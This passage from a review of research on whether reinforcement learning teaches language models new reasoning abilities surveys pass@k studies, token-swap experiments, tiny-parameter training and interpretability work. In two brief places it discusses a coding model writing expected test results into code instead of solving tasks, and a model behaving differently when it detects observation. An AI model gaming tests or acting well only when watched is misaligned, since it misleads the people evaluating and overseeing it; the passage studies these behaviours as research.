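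They support their case with an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense objects through an electric field around their bodies. Researchers studied the fish's responses by applying signals to the whole body, and did not realise that prey produce small, local signals until they watched the fish hunt. When they applied signals of that kind, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

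This is a convincing argument against relying on internal evidence alone, but Chalmers doesn't do that, since his second principle also covers what a state leads to, including behaviour. He differs from Friedman and Duede over where to begin. For goals, they are probably right to start with behaviour, because a researcher has to know what a model reliably pursues before looking for whatever represents it. But they acknowledge that a model may act differently when it detects that someone is observing it. Internal evidence could then be the only way to tell whether the model behaves well in general or only when observed. Millière and Buckner recommend combining carefully controlled behavioural tests with experiments that alter a model's internal activity.

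### When the two explanations compete

We can explain a model's behaviour by its training and also by its goals, and the two explanations are compatible when they answer different questions. The CoinRun agent runs right because running right led to reward and the updates strengthened that behaviour, which explains how the agent came to act as it does. If we also say that its goal is to reach the right-hand end, we can predict that it will keep running right when the coin is behind it. Accepting this goal is no reason to reject the explanation from training, because training produced the goal.

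Explanations of what a model does compete when they predict different behaviour. Suppose that a programming model sometimes writes the expected test results into its code instead of solving the problem. It may have learned a trick that it uses whenever a task resembles those in training, or it may be trying to pass the tests or to please whoever grades the work. All three explanations predict the same code in training. If a new kind of test makes the trick useless, a model that wants to pass should look for another way, unlike one that has only learned the trick. If the instructions say that the tests don't count and that an expert will read the code, a model that wants a good grade should solve the problem properly, while one that wants to pass the tests might still cheat. Experiments on reward-seeking set up conflicts of this kind.

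A goal explanation can do better than its rivals in such a comparison only if someone names the goal beforehand. After the fact, any behaviour fits the claim that the model wanted to do what it did. Training explanations can be just as empty, since one can always say that some earlier update must have strengthened whatever the model has just done. The trick, the wish to pass and the wish for a good grade are worth distinguishing because each rules out some behaviour.

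## Can a trained model solve what its base model cannot?

On the selection view, a base model given enough attempts should solve every problem that its trained successor can, whereas the construction view predicts exceptions. The best-known test is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which uses pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning.

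### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six benchmarks ranging from school word problems to AIME 2024. The base and trained versions of each model received the same prompt, without worked examples. The trained versions came from several groups, so the result doesn't depend on one team's methods.

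The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO and tested it at several points on competition problems it had not trained on:

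| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The same thing happened on the training problems. The score with one attempt rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while the score with 256 attempts fell from 67.2% to 64.3%.

Because averages can hide individual successes, Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. With 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the base and trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved the same 19, only the base model solved another four, and neither solved the remaining seven. On MATH-500, with 128 attempts per problem, the trained model solved about five problems that the base model did not. The base model solved all of these when it had 1,024 attempts.

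Six reinforcement learning algorithms produced similar results. Sampling 32 answers per question in training instead of 8 slightly improved the trained model's score at large k, but the base model still scored higher. Training also makes a model's answers less varied, so the researchers raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. This reduced the difference in scores but did not eliminate it.

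Yue and colleagues' largest test used Magistral-Medium, a commercial model from Mistral. With one attempt per problem, it solved about seven more AIME 2024 problems than the model it was trained from, but this lead shrank as both models were given more attempts. They leave open whether the pattern would hold if developers used as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

### Lucky guesses and borrowed solutions

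A base model could outscore the trained model at large k by guessing. To check this, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On the school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could sometimes answer correctly without reasoning. The base model had a sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six.

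These numbers are small, but the result is the same in programming, where a lucky guess would have to pass every test. In one stretch of about 50 problems, the base model solved 23, including 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that all the reasoning paths of the trained models already exist in the base models. Their evidence is perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A low perplexity means that the model gives the tokens of a text high probability on average. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the more typical of the base model's own. But this comparison used only two problems, and an average can hide one very unlikely step. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens depends on a single token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That token raises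 the solution's perplexity by only about 1.4%, so the perplexity looks ordinary even though the base model would almost never write the solution.

Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and the resulting model beat its base model at every k, including the largest. We would expect this if reinforcement learning is limited by which solutions the model tries, since the model has to find a good solution before it can learn from it. In distillation, the stronger model provides the solutions.

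### Solutions gained and lost

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, made the comparison on a larger scale. (This is not the team that found the leaked test problems.) They used up to 8,192 attempts per question, on mathematics, science, programming and factual questions, and counted how many questions each model gained or lost through reinforcement learning:

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
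|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some of these changes are noise. An unchanged model tested twice would also solve some questions in only one of the tests, because it rarely solves them. But its gains and losses would be about equal, and 48 against 175 is far from equal. The difference in the last row, 16 against 23, could easily be chance.

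The simplest form of the selection view cannot explain the losses. According to the reweighting formula, training multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, which is at least one. Wu and colleagues prove that such a change cannot lower pass@k for any k. Real training must therefore do something else as well, probably because all questions share the same parameters, so an update that helps with one question can hurt another.

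Training on worked solutions also did better than reinforcement learning when the models had many attempts at each problem. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems, one on worked solutions and the other with reinforcement learning. With one attempt at each Minerva problem, the reinforcement learning copy solved 40.8% and the copy trained on worked solutions solved 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the copy trained on worked solutions solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2%, and the reinforcement learning copy 55.2%.

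### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen and colleagues argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that these studies use the wrong measure, because pass@k gives full credit for a right answer with faulty reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which ByteDance and its partners trained from it by reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model checked each solution several times.

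The base model caught up as usual when only the answer counted, but when the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to k = 1,024. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data ended. The models differed little on two easier benchmarks, which the base model could solve with correct reasoning within a few attempts, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

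They also explain why rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning even when the reasoning itself isn't scored. Sound reasoning usually leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are sound, and that sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10%. In a large group of samples, GRPO then gives sound solutions an average advantage of +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36. The argument fails where a faulty habit produces right answers. In Wen and colleagues' training run, even after the model had begun to answer nearly all the easy training questions correctly, many of its correct answers to them still came with flawed reasoning.

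This reply weakens Yue and colleagues' result without overturning it. They read solutions to only a handful of problems and checked only whether the base model had ever produced a sound one. It could have done so much less often than the trained model. But the judge in the newer study may favour trained models' thorough style over base models' terse style, and a lead that persists to 1,024 attempts could still close at 10,000. The improvement in sound reasoning on AIME 2024 appeared within the first 20 training steps, which seems too fast for the model to have learned much that was new. Training seems more likely to have selected sound methods over unsound ones.

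### Longer and staged training

Another reply is that most training runs stop too early. ProRL, a method from Nvidia, runs GRPO for much longer than usual and tries to keep the model exploring, for example by periodically replacing the reference model it is trained to stay close to. Its developers reported that it extended what a small model could solve, particularly on puzzles where the base model did badly.

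The gains and losses support part of this claim. Of the 48 questions ProRL gained, 39 were outside mathematics. On a puzzle called boxnet, ProRL still led its base model by 49% to 35% with 16,384 attempts. But ProRL lost more than three times as many questions as it gained. *The Invisible Leash?* has eight authors, four of whom had worked on ProRL, so this finding is hard to dismiss as biased against the model.

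Some of the apparent gain came from how the answers were formatted. ProRL had learned the format that the checker accepted by training on puzzles of this kind, while the base model might write a fraction in a notation that the checker rejected. Wu and colleagues had to clarify the instructions and rewrite the program that read the answers before they could compare the two models fairly.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that both sides are right about different phases of training, which first narrows what a model can solve and later widens it. The available checkpoints don't show this pattern. In Yue and colleagues' run, coverage kept falling to the end. In a run that Wu and colleagues followed, after 30 steps a small model had gained 13 olympiad problems and lost 22, and after 300 steps it had gained 5 and lost 61. On two other benchmarks, coverage rose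 for a while and then fell below its starting point. Widening might begin later than these runs could show, but ProRL's net loss makes that less likely, at least for mathematics.

Staged training has produced larger gains. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers first gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the limit of its ability. They then trained it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, half of them just beyond it. Finally, they applied GRPO to a range of problems suited to the model's current level. They repeated the cycle three times.

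Across five models and three benchmarks, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Reinforcement learning cannot explain the whole gain, because the models also learned from a stronger model's solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that such solutions help a model solve problems its base model cannot. The new finding is that about 60 solutions were enough. These cannot have contained the answer to every newly solved problem, so the model must have applied what it learned from them more widely.

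### Programs the base model never wrote

A stronger test needs problems on which the base model fails completely. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built the DELTA benchmark for this purpose in *RL Grokking Recipe*. Its most unusual problems come from Manufactoria, an old computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for these factories, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. In one family of problems, the factory must accept exactly those robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

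Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in this family with 128 attempts each. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, made no progress because every answer scored zero. So the researchers first rewarded the model for the fraction of tests each program passed. This helped for about 100 steps and then stalled, with almost no program fully correct. They then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

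This is the clearest case of a trained model solving what its base model could not, and training used the ordinary reward during the long plateau. The plateau may be less puzzling given how many programs the model sampled. At 768 per step, it wrote about 346,000 in those 450 steps, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have given it about 35 correct programs to learn from. The partial credit had evidently made successes common enough to find, though still rare.

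Some easier problems could replace partial credit. Practice on recognising other tape patterns prepared the model for the target family, but practice on equally difficult problems about reading tapes as binary numbers did not. On a harder family, the success rate stayed at zero throughout, even with partial credit. Sun and colleagues found a similar limit in a second set of tasks, in which models write programs to simulate bouncing balls. After training on separate skills, a model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of them, but almost none that needed a qualitatively different solution.

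### Fixing what pretraining contains

Nobody outside Alibaba knows what Qwen3's pretraining data contained, and even an invented language may resemble something in it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by generating all the data themselves. (This is Xiang Yue, not the Yang Yue who led the pass@k study.) They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right.

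They then applied GRPO to problems of different lengths. On problems within the pretraining range, training raised the score with one attempt but never the score with 128, whichever problems they trained on. This reproduces Yue and colleagues' result. On longer problems, however, training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised the score with 128 attempts. It did so on problems of that length and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed. The largest gain was 42%. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard helped much less.

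Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides had been testing different parts of the same range of tasks. Mathematics benchmarks cover material that is common in pretraining data, while studies that find new abilities mostly use artificial tasks that pretraining hardly covered. The result also agrees with Ran-Milo and colleagues' finding about easy examples, although here "easy" is relative to what the model can already do.

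A further experiment measured how much prior exposure a model needs before reinforcement learning can extend its abilities. The same arithmetic can appear in different settings, for example as a question about animals in a zoo or about teachers in a school. The researchers pretrained models on problems of every length in one setting but only on the simplest, two-operation problems in another, and varied how common these simple problems were. All the models then had the same reinforcement learning on both settings. When the second setting had been almost absent from pretraining, the models did not learn to solve longer problems in it. When the second setting made up about 1% of the pretraining data, they did learn to solve them, with gains of up to 60%.

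Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning. It keeps the next-token objective but uses a narrower selection of text, close to the tasks that come later. With total computation held fixed, mid-training plus reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. Comparisons between a "base" model and its successor therefore depend on whether researchers count mid-training as part of the base model's training. Some models described as base models in the literature have already been through such a stage, and the one ProRL started from had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

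### Better steps and longer problems

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that training on problems of 12 operations can help with problems of 18 simply by making each step more reliable. Because per-step accuracies multiply, raising accuracy per step from 30% to 70% raises success on five-step problems from 0.24% to 17%. The same arithmetic produces abrupt jumps in test scores.

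To test this, they invented notations for four algebraic systems, one of them based on the moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations. After training, the models could solve some expressions that they had almost never solved before. Success on a whole expression correlated strongly with the product of the success rates on its steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Some skills got worse while the average improved, as in the counts of gains and losses.

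Yuan and colleagues found nearly the opposite with their string functions, where reinforcement learning on single functions did little to improve performance on combinations. The two results are compatible if the models had different weaknesses. Yuan and colleagues' model failed mostly because it ignored part of the combination, and improving at single steps cannot fix that. Wang and colleagues' explanation works only for a model that can already combine the steps.

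They call the result a genuinely new capability because they treat a problem as beyond a model if its success rate is below about 2.3%. That threshold is high, since a model that succeeds in 0.24% of attempts would solve the problem about 27% of the time with 128 attempts and 92% with 1,024. The claim is more reasonable for longer problems. With ten steps, the same improvement takes the model from one success in 170,000 attempts to one in 35.

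### How many failures make "never"?

Whether an ability counts as new depends on how many attempts the base model gets. On Wu and colleagues' dice puzzle, the base model solved no questions with up to four attempts at each. It solved 48% with 1,024 attempts and all of them with 8,192. The trained model, ProRL, needed only 32 attempts to solve them all. If the researchers had stopped at four attempts, they could have concluded that training gave the model a new ability.

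A run of failures only puts an upper limit on the success rate. After n failures and no successes, the 95% limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 2.3% for 128 attempts, 0.29% for 1,024 and 0.037% for 8,192. If the true rate is one in a million, a test with 1,024 attempts will miss it 99.9% of the time, and it would take about three million attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one success. No test of this kind can distinguish a very rare ability from an absent one. DELTA's result is somewhat stronger than its 128 attempts suggest, because there were no successes on any of the 100 problems. For the family as a whole, that puts the average success rate below about 0.023%.

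Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, tried to build a better test from ordinary school-competition mathematics. They started with 53,682 problems and removed those with ambiguous answers or missing pictures. They kept problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had failed 16 times, took a random sample, and discarded problems if neither of two stronger models could reproduce the official answer. They then gave about 20 open models 1,024 attempts at each of the remaining 184 problems. At least one model failed on 181 of them, and all 11 base models failed on 41.

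Much of the work went into checking answers. Common checking programs reject correct answers for trivial reasons, such as reading only the first answer in a solution when the model later corrected itself. With 1,024 attempts per problem, these rejections can make a solvable problem look impossible, while accepting wrong answers can make a model look more capable than it is.

Models trained by reinforcement learning, including ProRL's, did poorly on these problems. Newer Qwen3 models did better, presumably because their training data were closer to the problems. Mayilvahanan and colleagues treat every problem that a trained model solves as an extension of its base model's ability, since the base model solved none. But their selection method can include problems that the base model is able to solve. A base model with a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem will fail 1,024 times in a row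 about 36% of the time, which puts the problem in the benchmark. Given another 1,024 attempts, the same model would probably solve it. A fair comparison therefore needs a fresh set of attempts by the base model. Someone would also have to check the reasoning behind a lone success, because the answers are all whole numbers, which a model could guess.

### What would separate the remaining views

Most of these findings are compatible once the conditions are specified. On material that pretraining covered well, reinforcement learning makes correct answers more frequent, but given a few hundred attempts or more, the trained model usually fails on a few problems that the base model can solve. On problems slightly beyond that material, the trained model can solve some that the base model could not solve in 128 or even 1,000 attempts, as also happened in the letter game. On problems further beyond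 it, reinforcement learning fails unless partial credit, suitable easier problems or a stronger model's solutions first make some success possible. The effect of training length is less clear, because in the longest run with a published count, the model became able to solve some problems and lost the ability to solve others.

The remaining disagreement is about single steps. Reinforcement learning may only make the model more likely to take steps that the base model already takes occasionally, in which case every new solution is a combination of those steps. Or it may sometimes add a step that the base model would almost never take. Counting solved problems cannot settle this, because we would expect the base model to fail on long problems in either case.

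Researchers could test this with a model whose pretraining data they control. They would collect the trained model's solutions to problems that the base model never solves, cut each solution before every step, and have the base model continue from each cut thousands of times. This would measure how often the base model takes each step, which takes far less compute than sampling until it produces a whole solution. Multiplying these rates would predict how often the base model solves the problem by that route. If the predicted rate were one in 20,000, there should be a 95% chance of at least one success in 60,000 fresh attempts.

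If the base model succeeded about as often as predicted, or more often because it found other routes, training would only have made steps the base model could already take more reliable. If many solutions depended on a step that the base model never took in thousands of continuations of the text before that step, that would be strong evidence against the selection view.

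## What training changes inside the model

Researchers can compare a base model with the same model after reinforcement learning by giving both the same text and checking, one token at a time, whether they would write the same token next. If reinforcement learning builds new procedures, we might expect the trained model to choose tokens that the base model gives a very low probability.

### Comparing the models token by token

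Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, 2026) compared four pairs of base and trained models on MATH-500. The base model wrote each answer, always choosing its most probable token. At every position, they recorded the token the trained model would have chosen.

| Base model and training method | Different token, in the base model's top five | Different token, outside the top five |
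|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% |

Where the models disagreed, the trained model's token was on average about the base model's second choice. Akgül and colleagues summarise this as a change at 1–3% of positions, always to a token in the base model's top five. This is slightly too strong, because 0.12% of tokens came from outside the top five, or about one in a 1,000-token answer.

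The models mostly disagreed where the base model was uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token, 0.69 if it splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and 1.61 if it splits it evenly among five. Entropy was about 8 to 13 times as high where the models disagreed as where they agreed.

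To test whether these few tokens caused the higher scores, Akgül and colleagues had the base model answer again and substituted the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed. The score matched the trained model's exactly, but this was almost guaranteed. Both models always write their most probable token, so replacing the base model's token at every disagreement reproduces the trained model's answer.

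The researchers also tested two variations. In the first, they substituted a random token from the base model's top 20. This did not help and often lowered the score, so it matters which token replaces the original. In the second, they used the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, which is slightly more uncertainty than an even choice between three tokens. This matched the trained model's score for one pair, came close for another and substantially raised the score for the other two. The base model's uncertainty therefore largely shows where training makes a difference, although the trained model still had to supply the right token.

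Akgül and colleagues then built a substitute for reinforcement learning that needs little compute, called ReasonMaxxer. The base model answers each of 150 problems 20 times, and the researchers keep 50 problems that it gets right only some of the time. Each answer gets an advantage A, calculated as in GRPO. At uncertain positions, the loss is −A × ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the answer's token at that position. At all other positions, a penalty keeps the model close to the base model.

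This method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 35.1% to 47.2% for about $5. Two public models that other groups had trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning scored 41.0% and 48.5%. Their training cost an estimated $600 and $6,300.

Akgül and colleagues describe ReasonMaxxer as free of reinforcement learning, but its loss gives a policy gradient step on the model's own scored answers. It differs mainly in sampling only once and updating mostly at uncertain tokens. Its results show that much of the usual gain on these benchmarks doesn't require long exploration. Wrong answers still matter, as they did in the letter game. Without them, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained half as much on MATH-500.

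Some of the comparisons are weak. For Qwen3-4B, ReasonMaxxer's higher average came entirely from one competition, AMC 2023. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 5.0% there, down from 21.6% before that training. The drop suggests a problem with formatting or length rather than with reasoning.

### Swapping tokens in both directions

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. One was trained with GRPO and the other with DAPO, a variant that drops the penalty for drifting from the base model and lets a token's probability rise further in each update. On text written by each trained model, the base model's predictions were almost the same as the trained model's at more than 98% of positions for GRPO and more than 83% for DAPO.

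The researchers then swapped tokens where the predictions differed substantially. On AIME 2024, these swaps were enough to give one model roughly the accuracy of the other:

| Trained version | Trained model's tokens put into base model's answers | Base model's tokens put into trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38 per answer: from 8% to 25% | 29 per answer: from 26% to 8% |
| DAPO | 280 per answer: from 8% to 44% | 173 per answer: from 45% to 8% |

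Swapping tokens at every such position again turns one model almost into the other, so Meng and colleagues also stopped after a fixed number of swaps and let the original model finish alone. The base model's accuracy rose steadily with the number of swaps, and even the first few helped. In the reverse direction, a few early tokens from the base model made the trained model's answers worse, although most of these tokens looked reasonable to a reader.

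Training on worked solutions changed far more positions than reinforcement learning did, so further training does not always produce sparse changes. But some of the changes from reinforcement learning were less mild than those Akgül and colleagues found, because DAPO also overrode predictions the base model had been confident about. Where the predictions differed substantially, about 5% of the DAPO model's preferred tokens had a probability below 1% in the base model. The GRPO version had almost no such tokens and was much less accurate. Meng and colleagues suggest that these rare tokens may contribute to better reasoning. If they do, an average over all tokens would hide the changes that matter most to the construction view.

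### Reinforcement learning with 13 parameters

A change to a few tokens could still require a change to billions of parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how few are enough. A model stores most of its parameters in large matrices. A common shortcut, LoRA, freezes each matrix W and trains only a small addition to it. The researchers shrank this addition further:

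new W = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W and give the directions in which W acts most strongly. The matrices P are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v, which many of the model's matrices can share. Thirteen of these numbers take up 26 bytes.

Morris and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using GRPO on mathematics problems. GSM8K is a set of school word problems:

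| Parameters trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 55.2% |

Training thirteen numbers produced about two thirds of the average gain. Elsewhere, the paper gives the untrained model's GSM8K score as 76%, which makes the improvement on that test look much larger.

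Training on worked solutions needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well as training with a right-or-wrong reward. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because the reward carries at most one bit per answer, and the irrelevant features of the answers cancel out over many samples. A model that imitates a worked solution has to learn all the tokens, including those that don't matter.

An update of 26 bytes cannot hold the answers to thousands of problems. A standard bound makes this more precise. If b bits describe the update and the N training problems are a random sample, then with 95% probability, accuracy on new problems of the same kind is lower than on the training problems by at most

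√((b × ln 2 + ln 20) / 2N)

For 208 bits and GSM8K's 7,500 problems, the bound is about 10 percentage points. If all 7.6 billion parameters were updated, it would be far above 100 points and guarantee nothing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same kind of tiny update to derive more refined bounds. The 10-point bound assumes that the training problems did not leak into pretraining, which is doubtful for Qwen.

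The result also depends on the model. Llama needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen to do equally well. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training 196 parameters gave only 29% of the average gain from full training. On AIME 2024, the model scored 20% with 196 trained parameters and 40% after full training.

### Does a small change rule out a new ability?

Akgül and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning selects among solutions the base model already has rather than teaching it new capabilities, but this doesn't follow from the small number of changed tokens. An answer can consist entirely of plausible tokens and still be one the base model would practically never write. Suppose the trained model's answer differs from the base model's most likely token at 30 positions, and the base model gives each of the trained model's tokens there a probability of 0.3. The base model would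 produce all 30 about once in five quadrillion attempts. Its chance of solving the problem is much higher, because some of the choices don't matter and other solutions may work.

Individual tokens are also too small to reveal a procedure. In most positions, a club chess player's five preferred moves probably include the one a grandmaster would choose, but the club player could not play a whole game as well as a grandmaster. Similarly, the macros in the letter game were new even though they consisted of familiar letters.

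Giving both models the same text also helps the base model. Once the trained model has written "let me check this by substitution", the base model can easily predict the check that follows. Nearly all the tokens in the check would then count as unchanged, even if the base model would rarely have started a check on its own.

The experiment with 13 parameters is better evidence for the selection view. Those parameters take up only 26 bytes, which leaves little room for a new procedure, so most of what the model used must have been in its weights already. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making answers longer. However, they tested only mathematics problems, many of which the model could already solve. They did not test tasks like those in DELTA, where the base model failed completely. If such a small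 update were enough there too, the case for the selection view would be much stronger.

### Making a base model reason by adding vectors

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the difference between a base model and its trained successor from interpretable parts. They separated the kinds of reasoning step a model can take, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, from the ability to use each one when it helps.

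The researchers first looked for categories of reasoning in the trained model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. They averaged the activations over each sentence of the model's reasoning. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learned to approximate these averages by combining a few directions from a short list. Sentences that shared a direction formed a category, and a language model described what they had in common. The final lists had 5 to 15 categories. When the researchers repeated this five times for one model, about 93% of the directions matched between runs.

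To induce each kind of reasoning in the base model, the researchers then gave it the trained model's text and found the tokens it would not have chosen itself. For each kind of reasoning, they trained a vector that made the base model more likely to predict those tokens when added to its activations. A small additional network set the vector's strength.

Finally, they combined the parts into a hybrid. The base model writes the answer, while the trained model reads along. Where the trained model would choose a different token, the autoencoder uses its activations to pick a category, and the program adds that category's vector to the base model's activations. The base model still produces the token. The measure of success is

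recovery = (hybrid score − base score) / (trained score − base score)

On MATH-500, for example, Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1% and its successor trained by reinforcement learning scored 95.8%. The hybrid scored 81.8%, recovering 60% of the difference. Across three benchmarks, average recovery was about 76% for four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for models trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. The 11% average seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. Without it, the average would be about 8%.

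For the reinforcement learning pairs, the hybrid needed vectors at only about 5–12% of tokens. The researchers ran controls on two of these pairs, for which the full method recovered about 77%. Recovery fell to 20–28% with randomly chosen categories, and the hybrid did worse than the base model alone with random vectors.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while imitating another model teaches it new ones. This agrees with the pass@k results, in which a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k. But the average recovery of 76% is high largely because it includes easy problems and small models. On the two harder benchmarks, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning had a recovery of only about 52%. The unrecovered part could be due to new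 kinds of reasoning or to a failure to find good enough vectors. The researchers acknowledge the same ambiguity for models trained by imitation.

The hybrid also relies on the trained model to fit the vectors and to determine when to apply them. All four reinforcement learning models started from Qwen2.5, a family in which Gandhi and colleagues had found checking and backtracking before any reinforcement learning.

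Even if the conclusion is right, learning when to use a method is a large part of learning to reason. A student who knows how to do a proof by contradiction but never sees when to try one will fail to solve many problems.

### Backtracking from an existing signal

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) investigated where backtracking comes from, using Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. GPT-4o marked the sentences in which the trained model changed its approach. The researchers had the base model read the same text and averaged its activations roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each of these sentences. They subtracted its average activation across the text, which left a direction associated with upcoming backtracking.

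Adding this direction to the trained model's activations made the model write words such as "wait" much more often, but adding it to the base model's activations had no such effect. The direction did not simply make the word "wait" more probable, and adding random noise had a much smaller effect. The researchers also calculated a direction from the trained model's own activations. It had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the first, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, and it also caused backtracking only in the trained model.

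The base model therefore already detected something that often comes before backtracking, but did not backtrack in response. Ward and colleagues could not identify it, and their tests of whether it was uncertainty were inconclusive. The direction is also only part of the mechanism, because it is active in much ordinary text and backtracking sometimes occurs without it.

Venhoff and colleagues tested the same two models, and their vectors recovered almost none of the difference in scores. The two results are consistent if the model already had the signal from pretraining, as the selection view would suggest, but learned a new response to it in later training. However, DeepSeek trained this model by imitation, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning has the same effect.

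### Tracing steps that the model does not write

Comparisons of written text can miss reasoning that happens within a forward pass, and what a model writes is an unreliable record of how it reached its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced some of this unwritten reasoning in Claude 3.5. They approximated parts of the network with easier-to-interpret units called features, and mapped how these influenced one another on a particular prompt.

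When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used the state as an intermediate step, as small transformers do after training on artificial facts.

The same team found planning when the model wrote rhyming lines. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for the word "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Training on next-token prediction can encourage such planning, because a network that has already represented a likely ending can more easily predict the words in the middle of the line.

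Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose three levels of understanding for interpreting such findings. At the lowest level, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing, as when one feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. At the next, it represents facts about the world or the current state of a game. At the highest, it has a circuit that applies a general rule instead of storing separate facts. They require evidence beyond correlation, such as the finding that strengthening the bridge feature made a model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

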